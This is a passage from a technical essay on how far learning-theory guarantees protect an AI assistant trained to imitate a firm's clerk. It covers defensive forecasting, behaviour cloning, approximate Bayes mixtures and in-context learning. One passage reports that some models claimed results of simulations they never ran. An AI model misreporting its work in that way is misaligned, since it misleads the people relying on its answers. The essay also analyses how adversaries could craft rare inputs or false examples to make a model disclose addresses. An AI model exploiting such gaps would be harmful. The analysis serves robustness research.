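One can think of S(p) as the stake of a bettor who expects the past errors to continue. He gains (y − p) × S(p). The method chooses a p at which he gains nothing, whatever the clerk does:

- If S(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1, because y − 1 cannot be positive.
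- If S(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0, because y − 0 cannot be negative.
- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If the tests are continuous in p, S is zero somewhere in between, and a binary search finds the place.

Two tests are enough for an example. The first always has the value 1, so its account, A, is the total error. The second has the value p, so its account, B, gives more weight to errors made at high forecasts. Then S(p) = A + Bp. Suppose the clerk contradicts the forecast whenever he can:

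| Late claim | A before | B before | Forecast | Clerk's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (any would do) | refund | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | refusal | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | refund | +1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 2/3 | | |

On the second claim, S(p) = 0.5 + 0.25p is positive for every p, so the forecast is 1. On the third, S(p) is negative for every p, so the forecast is 0, which leaves B unchanged. On the fourth, S(p) = 0.5 − 0.75p is zero at p = 2/3, so the forecast is two thirds.

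The clerk has done his worst and the accounts are still small. To see why they stay small, square each account and add up the squares. One more claim changes this sum by

2 × (y − p) × S(p) + (y − p)² × (the sum of the squared test values).

The first term is never positive, because the method chose p to ensure this. The second is at most M², where M² is the largest possible sum of squared test values. After T claims, the sum of squares is therefore at most M²T, and no single account can be further from zero than M√T. In the example, M² is 2, so the sum of squares after three claims can be at most 6, and it is actually 0.81.

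How useful the result is depends on the tests. Perdomo and Recht show that with the first test alone, the method amounts to repeating the previous outcome, and its total error never exceeds 1. But if the clerk alternated between refunds and refusals, every forecast could be completely wrong, with errors that cancel in the total because they are too low and too high in turn.

Perdomo and Recht recover strict calibration by rounding the forecast at random. On a grid of tenths, 0.62 becomes 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0.7 with probability 0.2. With a suitable grid, the total error at each grid point is on the order of T to the power 2/3. For a million letters, T to the power 2/3 is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

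A firm that adopts this approach can keep the kind of guarantee that a Bayes mixture offers. Vovk (2018), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proves that for yes-or-no outcomes defensive forecasting keeps the log loss within ln K of that of the best of K experts, which is the log(1/w) bound for equal weights. His proof also covers experts whose advice depends continuously on the forecast itself, such as one who always recommends a less extreme probability than the forecaster's.

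### Passing for the source of the data

Outcome indistinguishability generalises the idea from forecasts to whole simulated outcomes. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) describes two worlds, one in which real life produces the outcomes and one in which a computer draws them from the predictor's probabilities. The predictor succeeds if no test in a given set can distinguish the two.

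In the online form there need not be a true distribution at all, since an adversary may have picked each outcome. A test f gives a score to each combination of letter, forecast and answer. For every test on the list, the gap

| total score with the clerk's actual answers − expected total score with answers drawn from the forecasts |

has to grow more slowly than the number of letters. For yes-or-no answers, this is the bookkeeping of the last section in another form. On a single letter, the score with the real answer minus the expected score with a drawn one equals

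(f's score for a refund − f's score for a refusal) × (y − p),

so defensive forecasting keeps the total small if the list of tests includes the first factor.

In the version that Dwork and colleagues study, a test may use the letter, its history, the announced probability and one answer, but not the predictor's code. The adversary may know the whole history before choosing an outcome, and in some cases the current forecast too. The list of tests can be infinite. S(p) depends only on products of test values, and for some large families a simple formula, called a kernel, gives the sum of all these products. Each test in such a family has a norm, which measures its complexity, and the test's error limit is proportional to its norm.

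A letter-writer chooses among many possible words, which makes the no-gain forecast much harder to find. With two outcomes, the forecast is a point where a curve crosses zero. With d outcomes, no efficient general method is known for finding a single such forecast. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, instead draw the forecast from a probability distribution under which the tests gain almost nothing on average, whichever outcome follows. Their algorithm finds this distribution in time polynomial in d and logarithmic in the number of steps so far. The opponent may know the distribution, but he has to choose the outcome without knowing which forecast was drawn.

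The gap for each test grows in proportion to √T, so the average error per step falls as 1/√T, which is the best possible rate. When the outcome is one of d labels, the tests may depend on the entire predicted distribution. When it is a number between −1 and 1, they may depend only on the distribution's moments up to a fixed degree (the averages of the number, its square and so on). When it is a vector in the unit ball, they may depend only on means and covariances.

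One of Farina and Perdomo's examples is a language model that predicts the next token. The tests look at the preceding text through a frozen network's numerical representation of it, and score each possible next token by a linear function of that representation. The average gap is at most

4 × (the test's norm) × √(G/T),

where G is the largest squared length of the representation. If G and the norm are both 1, the gap after a million tokens is at most 0.004 per token, or 4,000 in total. This doesn't mean that the predicted distributions are close to the true ones. Farina and Perdomo explicitly disclaim that, and if an adversary picks the tokens, there may be no true distribution for them to be close to.

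### Good forecasts from poor rules

Tests can also produce accurate forecasts when every available rule is poor. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) starts from a class of weak rules for yes-or-no outcomes. Its algorithm keeps the errors nearly uncorrelated with every weak rule and with the forecast itself. In the example, account B handles the correlation with the forecast. Noarov and Roth prove two guarantees against an adaptive adversary.

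The first guarantee is that, on every sequence, the Brier score is at most that of the best weighted sum of weak rules, plus a term of order Λ/√T, where Λ limits the total size of the weights. This guarantee is of little use if no such sum predicts well.

The second needs a condition on the sequence. However the steps are weighted between 0 and 1, as long as the average weight is at least ρ, some weak rule must have a correlation of at least γ with the outcomes. The average size of the error is then at most the larger of ρ and a term of order 1/(γ²T), up to logarithmic factors.

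The proof weights each step by the size of the forecaster's error there. The errors are nearly uncorrelated with every weak rule, so no weak rule does much better than guessing under these weights. If the errors were large on average, the weights would violate the condition. Persistent large errors therefore prove that the condition is false, and they show on which steps the weak rules fail.

Noarov and Roth tested this on an artificial stream with 100 pairs of opposite rules. The better rule in each pair was right about 79 per cent of the time, and a vote among those 100 was always right, but the algorithm wasn't told which rules these were. Over 3,000 steps, it misclassified an average of 0.26 per cent of outcomes across 20 runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for a standard gradient-boosting method and 18 per cent for a single classifier without boosting. On four real data streams, its Brier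 score was clearly the best on two, level with the best on a third and slightly worse on the fourth. No opponent reacted to the forecasts in any of these streams, so the results are evidence of ordinary accuracy, and the worst-case guarantee depends on the proofs.

### A thousand errors in a million letters

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to every letter, the clerk sends the real one, and the assistant updates its accounts. After a million letters, √T is 1,000. If one of the tests picks out late claims, then, ignoring constants, the expected number of refunds for late claims in the assistant's drafts is within about 1,000 of the number the clerk granted. This holds even if the clerk changes his policy every week or decides arbitrarily. An error of one letter in a thousand is probably acceptable to a firm forecasting its refund bill.

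But the bound allows all of that error to fall on 1,000 letters that an adversary chooses. On each of them, the assistant could be certain of a refund that the clerk refuses, while its other 999,000 forecasts are exactly right. If some kind of letter arrives only 500 times, the bound gives no protection for that kind, because the errors can't add up to more than 500. The limit also grows with the number of letters, reaching 10,000 after a hundred million, whereas the mixture's allowance stays at 20 bits.

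Noarov and Roth have a variant whose guarantees hold on every run of consecutive steps. The error on a run of n steps is on the order of √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This makes it harder for an adversary to concentrate the errors in one week. But the constants in the proof are probably too large for the guarantees to help with 1,000 letters out of a million, and the adversary can spread his letters out.

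The bound is tighter for things the clerk never does. Dwork and colleagues' bound replaces T with the sum of p(1 − p) over the letters, where p is the forecast probability, and this sum is small when the forecasts are close to zero. Suppose a separate forecaster predicts only whether a reply discloses an address, using m yes-or-no tests, one of which covers every letter. If the clerk never discloses one, and D is the sum of all the forecast probabilities of a disclosure, the bound becomes D ≤ √(1 + mD), so D is at most slightly more than m. With 100 tests, drafts that follow these forecasts would disclose at most about 100 addresses, however many letters arrive. A mixture whose class includes the clerk's true model, with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, has a lower limit of 14, but the limit of 100 requires no model of the clerk.

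These guarantees do not cover a pattern that none of the listed tests detects. Suppose the clerk grants every late claim in English and refuses every one in Welsh, the two are equally common, and the tests ignore language. A forecast of 50 per cent for every claim passes all the tests, although it is off by 50 percentage points each time. The firm can add a test for language, but an attacker will look for a feature that nobody thought to test. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* proves that a forecaster can pass every test a computer could run, all at once, but no computer could then run the forecasting method, just as none can run Solomonoff's mixture.

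A good record on a list of tests the assistant's designers had already seen is also weak evidence that the assistant has learned anything about the clerk. As *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* observes, a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass for an expert who knows the true process. An auditor would learn more from tests the designers had not seen.

All of these methods need the clerk's answer after every letter, and the same survey calls this a crucial hypothesis. If he stops answering, the accounts stop changing, and the assistant has no more protection against a repeated hostile letter than a network with frozen weights.

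## How much of the guarantee survives when a network is trained on a fixed data set?

A network with frozen weights keeps the accuracy it had when training ended, and the firm knows that accuracy only as an average. Suppose that, on letters from the same source as the file, the KL divergence between the clerk's distribution and the network's, taking the clerk's as the true one, averages ε = 0.01 bits per letter. The firm would have to infer this figure, because the log loss it measures also includes the clerk's own inconsistency. A loss of 0.82 bits per late claim means a divergence of 0.01 only if a perfect copy of the clerk would have a loss of 0.81.

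To compute the average, one multiplies the divergence on each possible letter by the letter's probability and adds up the products. None of the products is negative, so none can exceed the total. For a letter with probability p, therefore,

divergence on that letter ≤ ε/p.

The limit is 10 bits if p is one in a thousand and 10,000 bits if p is one in a million. There is no limit for a letter that never occurs in the training source, because it adds nothing to the average however badly the assistant answers it.

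Ten bits of divergence is enough for a serious failure. An assistant could copy the clerk perfectly on 999 letters in a thousand and disclose an address 99.9 per cent of the time on the remaining one. If the same divergence were spread evenly across the letters, the assistant would disclose an address in 0.7 per cent of replies. Over a million ordinary letters, the concentrated flaw causes fewer disclosures, about 1,000 compared with 6,900, but it lets a customer who discovers the right letter get an address almost every time he sends it.

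The average also limits the effect of a change in the mix of letters. If no letter becomes more than M times as common as it was, each product in the sum grows by a factor of at most M, so the new average is at most Mε. With M = 5 that is 0.05 bits, and at most 3.4 per cent of replies can contain disclosures. With M = 100 it is 1 bit, and up to half of replies can. An opponent who sends the same letter repeatedly makes M equal to 1/p, which gives ε/p again. Restricting an opponent's choice of letters therefore helps to the extent that it keeps M small.

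### Errors that lead to further errors

The assistant's replies also affect which letters arrive next. Ross and Bagnell's bound of T²ε allows for this, where ε is now the rate of wrong replies in correspondence that the clerk conducts. At each of T letters, the assistant has about an ε chance of departing from what the clerk would have written. In the worst case, the customer's next letter is then unlike anything in the file, and every remaining reply is wrong. Since each of the T letters can start a run of up to T wrong replies, the expected number of wrong replies is at most T²ε. For 100 letters and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 wrong replies, compared with an expected 0.1 if the assistant's replies had no effect on later letters. Cohen and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell reduced the bound to Tε with a different training method, for environments in which one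 can more or less recover from a mistake.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training with log loss can avoid the square without changing how the data are collected. The older analysis counted wrong actions one at a time. Log losses add up to the loss on the whole series of replies, so minimising their sum fits whole correspondences. Suppose the class contains the clerk's true policy and training finds the model with the lowest log loss on n correspondences. Let D be the Hellinger distance, as defined earlier, between the clerk's distribution over whole correspondences and the assistant's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

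D ≤ 2 × ln(number of models / δ) / n.

With 2²⁰ models and δ = 0.01, about 3,700 correspondences bring D down to 0.01. The natural logarithm of the number of models is 13.86, which is also the allowance, in nats, of a Bayes mixture with equal weights. The allowance therefore survives training in a sense, but only as an average over new correspondences from the same source. A complicated clerk also still takes far more data to imitate. If the class contains every program a megabyte long, reaching the same D takes about 1.1 billion correspondences.

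The bound doesn't depend on the length of a correspondence. If somebody scores whole correspondences from 0 to 1, the assistant's expected score is at most √D, or 0.1, below the clerk's. If the clerk never commits a particular act, the probability that the assistant commits it is at most D. The chance that the assistant discloses an address anywhere in a correspondence is therefore at most 1 per cent, whether the correspondence runs to ten letters or a thousand.

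In the proof for a clerk who follows a fixed rule, the errors don't multiply, because the clerk and the assistant write the same replies until their first disagreement and so face the same distribution of letters until then. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whichever of them conducts the correspondence. The older proof lost a factor of T in moving from the clerk's letters to the assistant's, a step that this proof avoids.

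This guarantee requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of the number of models grows with T, and the shortfall in the assistant's score can again grow as T². A clerk who decides partly at random is also harder to learn from, because the shortfall then shrinks only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that in this case, keeping the total shortfall fixed can require the number of demonstrations to grow as T², even if the learner can consult the expert throughout training. The guarantee also assumes that customers react to replies as the customers in the file did, and a hostile customer may not.

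Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts they trained by reinforcement learning. With scores adjusted for episode length, the imitators did no worse in longer episodes, and in the Atari game they did slightly better. The results for text generation were less clear.

### When no setting of the network matches the clerk

The bound on D also assumes realizability, but a network of limited size may have no setting that reproduces the clerk. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training may then not find a setting close to the best one available, and that the gap between the two can grow with the length of the text.

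Suppose each correspondence is a thousand tokens long and training chooses between two imperfect models. The first copies the clerk exactly, except in one correspondence in ten thousand, where it gives every token he writes half the probability it should. This adds 1,000 bits to its log loss on that correspondence, or 0.1 bits per correspondence on average. The second model's log loss is 0.09 bits too high on every correspondence because it discloses an address in 6 per cent of them. Training on a large enough file selects the second model because its average loss is lower. If the correspondences were only a hundred tokens long, the first model's average excess would be 0.01 bits and training would select it instead.

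Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the result can't be much worse than this if every model gives each action at least 1/W of the clerk's probability. The trained model's D is then at most of the order of T × log W times the best available D, ignoring sampling error and holding the accepted chance of failure fixed. Without a limit on W, there is no finite factor. If an otherwise excellent model gives probability zero to a single reply in the data, its log loss is infinite and training discards it.

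Changing the loss function helps, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can still be worse than the best available model by a factor proportional to T, however much data it has. Their example is weak, as they acknowledge, because the best model's error in it is only 2 to the power −T, so T times that error is still negligible. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, removes the growth with T. It compares models in pairs on whole sequences, using a bounded function in place of the logarithm, so one sequence that a model predicts very badly cannot outweigh thousands that it predicts well. But it has to search for the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks.

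### Networks trained to predict as a mixture would

A network's predictions can change as it reads, even when its weights are frozen. Suppose the firm trains a network on the files of many clerks, one after another, and later gives it a new clerk's letters and answers as input. To predict his next answer well, the network has to work out from the earlier ones what kind of clerk he is. The predictor with the lowest possible average log loss on such data is exactly a Bayes mixture, in which the prior weight of each kind of clerk is its share of the training data. A perfectly trained network would therefore have the mixture's guarantee within each input.

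In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate Solomonoff's mixture in this way. They trained five types of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. They used three kinds of data. The first came from Markov sources, where the probability of the next bit depends on the last few and an exact Bayes mixture can be computed. The second came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The third came from random programs run in a small programming language, a procedure that imitates sampling from Solomonoff's mixture with limits on running time and memory.

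On the Markov data, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matched the exact mixture's average regret, and in the plotted example its predictions were almost indistinguishable from the mixture's. On the program data, all the networks had less regret than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's regret, though Grau-Moya and colleagues call that bound loose. Transformers trained on the program data did somewhat better than chance on the algorithmic tasks.

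Average regret was measured on 6,000 test sequences for the Markov data and another 6,000 for the program data. A source with a prior weight of one in a million has a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of that size, so the test would almost certainly miss a failure on that source. Regret rose with the length of the program that generated a sequence, but it would also rise for an exact mixture, because longer programs have lower prior weights. The rise therefore doesn't show how much of the regret came from imperfect training.

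The networks were also tested on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. The Transformers failed on these even for the Markov data, where they had been almost perfect, while LSTMs, another type of network, still predicted well. The average loss does not limit the error at lengths that never occurred in training, so success there depends on the network's design. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal predictors. Whether language models trained on ordinary text predict as a mixture would is a separate empirical question.

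### A rare opening followed by ten thousand coin flips

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how imperfect training affects the mixture's guarantee. It calls a predictor ρ an approximation of the mixture ξ with error η if KL(ξ‖ρ) over the whole sequence is at most η bits. Equivalently, the predictor's total log loss over the sequence, averaged over the training source, is within η bits of the lowest possible. An excess of 0.01 bits per token over a thousand tokens therefore makes η 10 bits.

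Their first theorem concerns one environment at a time, where an environment is a component of the mixture, such as one kind of clerk. Let w be its prior weight, and measure error by the squared differences between true and predicted probabilities, summed over outcomes and expected over the whole sequence. Then

total squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

with the constant rounded. The first term is the usual guarantee of a Bayes mixture. The second is the ε/p argument again, applied to whole environments. With η = 0.01, an environment that makes up 1 per cent of the training data has a bound of 8.4. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the first term is 20, but the second is more than 10,000. To keep the second term as small as the first, training would have to bring η down to about 0.00002 bits for the whole sequence.

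A better proof could not remove the second term. Li and Teng take an opening that has probability q under the mixture but always occurs in one particular environment, whose later symbols are all fixed. They then alter the mixture so that it gives each bit probability one half for the next N symbols after this opening. This adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, and the mixture reaches each altered position with probability at most q, so the alteration adds at most qN to the average loss. If q is one in a million and η is 0.01, N can be 10,000. In the chosen environment, the altered predictor then gives probability one half to each of 10,000 fixed symbols in a row. For Solomonoff's mixture, infinitely many environments have a suitable opening, and the error is of the order of η × 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program.

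This shows that a low average loss is compatible with such a failure, though not that training produces one. But an opponent can search for such a failure, and if he can write the rare opening himself, its rarity in the training data does not protect the network.

If the environments occur as often as they did in training, the same predictor's average squared error across them exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69 × η, or 0.007 in the example. This is because the mixture's prediction is the weighted mean of its components' predictions. The average squared distance from a set of numbers to any guess equals their average squared distance to their mean, plus the squared distance from the guess to the mean. Only the last term is due to imperfect training, and η limits it. The result holds for squared error and KL divergence but not for the Hellinger distance, because the mixture doesn't minimise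 the average Hellinger distance.

A third theorem covers the cases in between. Suppose that in use, no environment is more than C times as common as in training. Compared with the ideal mixture for the new frequencies, the average excess error is at most

0.69 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

| C | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for a predictor with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
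| 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 2²⁰ | 13.9 | 7,900 |

Even the exact mixture pays something for a shift, because its prior weights no longer match the environments it meets, but that cost grows only with the logarithm of C. The cost of imperfect training grows with C itself, as in the simple bound of Mε. For small shifts, the network is nearly as good as the mixture, and for a shift towards one very rare environment, most of the guarantee is gone. (The last row is a slightly sharper version of the first theorem's bound.)

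All this takes η as given. With a finite data set, the expected value of η can be infinite. Suppose a clerk grants half his claims, and training must choose between a model that always grants and one that refuses a quarter of claims. If the data set happens to contain only grants, training selects the first model, whose log loss is infinite on the first refusal. Li and Teng show that the expected squared error is still bounded, with a sampling term that shrinks exponentially as the data set grows. However, the rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For sequences of only 20 fair coin flips, the proof requires on the order of a trillion examples before the exponential decline begins. Li and Teng report that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

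### Giving rare cases a larger share of the training

If rarity in the training data causes the weakness, one remedy is to make the important cases less rare. Suppose the firm reserves a share λ of its training for one family of environments. By Li and Teng's theorem, the average excess error on that family is of the order of log₂(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. For a family that made up one in a million of the original data, raising its share to 10 per cent reduces this expression from about 10,000 to 3.4. For the original data, λ is replaced by 1 − λ, and the expression rises only from 0.01 to about 0.16.

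Li and Teng conclude that when developers fine-tune a network on a new task, replaying some of the original data limits the damage to what it had already learned. They also conclude that the theorem supports combining real data with synthetic data, including the output of random programs like those Grau-Moya and colleagues used, since each source then has a guaranteed share. For an imitator, though, invented letters are useful only if somebody obtains the answers the clerk would give to them.

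The developers must also know in advance which family to protect. Li and Teng suggest labelling the training data by category and minimising the worst category's excess loss instead of the average, but rare environments within a category remain exposed. They also propose a method that needs no labels, which raises the log loss of each sequence to a power k of at least 2 before averaging, so that very large losses count for more. The term η/w then becomes its k-th root, but η now measures the excess in the new loss, and an additional term grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

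None of these bounds guarantees that training reaches a given η. A network of the same size may fit a broader mix of data less well, which would raise η. If η rises tenfold, a tenfold increase in a family's share λ leaves η/λ unchanged.

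## Do language models predict as a Bayesian would, on ordinary and on adversarial contexts?

A network with frozen weights keeps something like the mixture's guarantee within each text it reads if it predicts there almost as a Bayes mixture does. Its total loss on a correspondence then exceeds the loss of a component with prior weight w by at most

log(1/w) + the network's total excess loss over the mixture.

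If w is 2⁻²⁰ and the excess is at most 0.01 bits on each of 1,000 letters, the sum is at most 30 bits. An adversary chooses the letters, so the 0.01-bit limit would have to hold in every context, or prompt. Experiments can measure the excess only in particular contexts.

Most of these experiments concern in-context learning, where the model has to infer the rest of a task from examples in its context. The examples might be tosses of one coin or a clerk's past answers.

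### What a Bayesian does with a list of coin tosses

Suppose a context lists the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The order of heads and tails carries no information about the bias, so a Bayesian gives the same probability to any two lists of the same length with the same number of heads. Such data are called exchangeable. De Finetti proved the converse, that any predictor that treats an endless run of tosses as exchangeable is a Bayes mixture over possible biases. If shuffling the tosses changes a model's next prediction, the model is not an exact Bayesian about coins.

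In another test, the model continues the list itself. A Bayesian who starts with all biases of a coin equally likely and sees one head gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. If he imagines that toss, it is a head with probability 2/3, and his prediction for the toss after it rises to 3/4. It is a tail with probability 1/3, and the prediction falls to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is his original prediction. Imagined tosses contain no new information, so they can't change the prediction on average. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls a violation an introspective hallucination, because the model's own output shifts its predictions on average.

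Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a violation of either rules out exact Bayesian prediction on such data. But a predictor that always assigns heads a probability of one half, whatever the tosses show, passes both tests. It behaves like a Bayesian who was certain from the start that the coin was fair. A further test measures how fast the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks. For a Bayesian without such a fixed opinion, the range of plausible biases narrows in proportion to 1/√n after n tosses. This range can be estimated for a language model by sampling many continuations of the same list and measuring how much the frequency of heads varies between them.

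### Six models and a coin

Falck and colleagues ran the martingale and uncertainty tests on six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. They gave each model 50 tosses of a coin with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of heads, then had it generate more. When the models generated 25 tosses, most results fell within the range that a Bayesian would produce 95 per cent of the time, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, results fell outside that range more often.

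The models did worse on other data. When the context held 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it on short written records of patients' symptoms and illnesses. In the coin task, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate.

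Some of the drift over long runs may occur because the model stops treating the list as coin tosses. If the chance of this is 1 per cent at each step, the chance that it happens at some point is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. Falck and colleagues make this argument and therefore rely mainly on short runs. It is a weaker explanation for the failures on short runs of bell-curve data. Falck and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins because they were later trained to follow instructions. If so, GPT-3's results are the better guide to a pure imitator.

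They conclude that the tests falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. But the guarantee depends on how many bits of loss the violations add, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure. All six models are also old by now.

### What the wrong order costs

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) take a Bayesian's probabilities as the true ones, measure the model's expected excess log loss, and split it into two parts. One part remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orders of the examples, and the other comes from using a single order.

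Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 for one order of the tosses and 0.8 for another. The average of the two predictions is 0.7, which has no excess loss, but using one order picked at random has an average excess loss of 0.036 bits. The model is then Bayesian in expectation over orders, although its prediction for each order is wrong.

With 256 observations in the context, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 0.020 bits per prediction for coin tosses and 0.039 for a four-sided die. The larger Qwen2.5-14B had 0.011 and 0.022. Chlon and colleagues also checked whether a cruder rule explained the predictions equally well. A forecaster who repeats the observed frequencies gives probability zero to any face of the die that hasn't come up yet. After four rolls, the 7B model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian's than to this forecaster's by 0.76 bits. They were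 about as close to the predictions of a forecaster who adds one to every count as to the Bayesian's, but that rule is itself a Bayes mixture with a uniform prior.

The order of examples or passages affected loss much more in some practical tasks than in others. On a multiple-choice exam with eight worked examples, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.0023 nats per question. When the model answered questions from a set of evidence passages, averaging over orders of the passages lowered its loss by 0.104 nats, or 0.15 bits, per token. At that rate, the extra loss from using a single order reaches 20 bits after about 130 tokens, and 20 bits is the most a Bayesian mixture can ever lose relative to a component with a weight of 2⁻²⁰. The extra loss was only a tenth as large for Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, so the effect of order also depends heavily on the model.

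### Networks that practised on the test

The closest agreement with Bayesian prediction comes from networks trained only on the task being tested. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built artificial tasks that had a known exact posterior and that a network could not solve by memorising. Some tasks required ruling out hypotheses as evidence came in, and others required tracking a hidden state that changed at random. Small Transformers matched the exact posterior to within 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ bits. Networks of equal capacity without attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer use earlier parts of its input, did orders of magnitude worse.

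Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, provide a theorem for such cases. In their setting, each training context shows p examples of an unknown function with some noise, and the network predicts the function's value at a new point. Its average squared error splits exactly into two terms:

average squared error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The posterior variance is the error that an exact Bayesian would make too. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the Bayesian's. For a network with m learned features and N training contexts, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected gap is at most

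m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where d is the number of values in one example and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian's prediction varies with the examples. More data shrinks the last two terms quickly. The first is more stubborn. If each example has ten inputs and one output and α is 1, cutting that term to a tenth takes about 300,000 times as many features.

The proof behind "provably" in the title assumes that the examples are independent draws, that all values of the function lie within fixed limits, and that training finds the best parameters available. The network is also designed to give every example equal weight, so their order cannot affect its predictions. Language models are not designed this way, and much of their input is not exchangeable. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a more standard, GPT-2-type network on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. Its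 error closely followed the exact Bayesian's on 1,000 new contexts from the same source.

They also prove that if the inputs after training come from a different distribution, the gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions of contexts. The theorem assumes that the unknown functions and the noise stay as they were in training, so it doesn't cover someone who writes the examples and can therefore falsify the outputs too.

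### Working out the posterior in words

A model may also calculate a posterior explicitly instead of expressing one through its predictions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, the exact probabilities governing each experiment, and the results so far, then asked for the probability of each class. Five models answered without first writing out any reasoning, and all diverged widely from the exact posterior. They also gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than did a Bayesian who chose his own experiments.

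Three of the five models could also reason in text before answering. When they did, they came close to the exact posterior however many results they had seen, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version of the task, no formula gives the posterior, so one has to simulate it. Models recognised this, but some reported the output of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian's results.

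*From Prompts to Posteriors* contains evidence on both sides. It shows that recent models can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt states the prior and all the likelihoods. But nobody can write down those numbers for the clerk, and a model that can do the calculation doesn't necessarily use it to produce its ordinary next-word probabilities.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated probabilities for related events were consistent. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a basic rule of probability in three of 30 scenarios, and Gemma-4-31B in one. When each question went into a separate chat, almost every pairing of model and rule showed violations in more than half the scenarios. This matters to a firm that opens a new chat for every letter. A mixture uses one set of weights for all its letters, but nothing keeps a model's separate chats consistent with each other.

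In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to make language models themselves maintain full posteriors. They propose that a separate program hold explicit probabilities for a few quantities that matter to the task, and update them using the language model's output as evidence. The firm could use such a program to track the probabilities of the lenient and strict models of the clerk. The mixture's guarantee would then apply to the program's forecasts of refunds, but not to the wording of the letters, which the language model would still write.

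### Examples that mislead

If some of the examples in a context are false, an exact Bayesian may also make wrong predictions. A test that uses misleading contexts therefore has to compare the model with the exact posterior on the same false examples. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the model departed from Bayesian inference or made an error that an exact Bayesian would also make.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma-2 9B with a Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which flight the user prefers. The version that had learned from a Bayesian assistant's recommendations picked the same flight as the Bayesian 84 per cent of the time. The version that had learned from the users' actual choices, much as the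 firm's assistant learns from the clerk's actual answers, did so 69 per cent of the time. Picking at random would match the Bayesian 33 per cent of the time.

Neither shuffling the earlier rounds nor replacing one of the user's choices with a random one made a significant difference to either version. With three random choices, both versions agreed significantly less often with the Bayesian model, which saw the same choices. This may reflect harder decisions more than worse inference, because three random choices also leave the Bayesian model uncertain. Its two best flights may then be nearly tied, so a small error is enough to change the recommendation. Consistent with this, when the version trained on the Bayesian model's recommendations disagreed with it, that version gave the Bayesian model's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and its last choice 17 per cent. The test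 also used random choices, whereas an attacker would pick the false choices that do the most damage.

In a regression task, one false example can ruin even an exact posterior. Suppose a context lists ten measurements of an unknown quantity, each with a random error of standard deviation 1, and the prior for the quantity is a bell curve around 0 with the same standard deviation. The Bayesian's estimate is the sum of the measurements divided by 11. If an attacker replaces one measurement with 1,000, the estimate rises by about 91. A Bayesian whose class allows for one measurement in a hundred being a typing error would almost ignore the false value. A network that resists the attack would therefore give an estimate close to the second Bayesian's and far from the first's, so "agreement with the exact posterior" is well defined only for a specified class.

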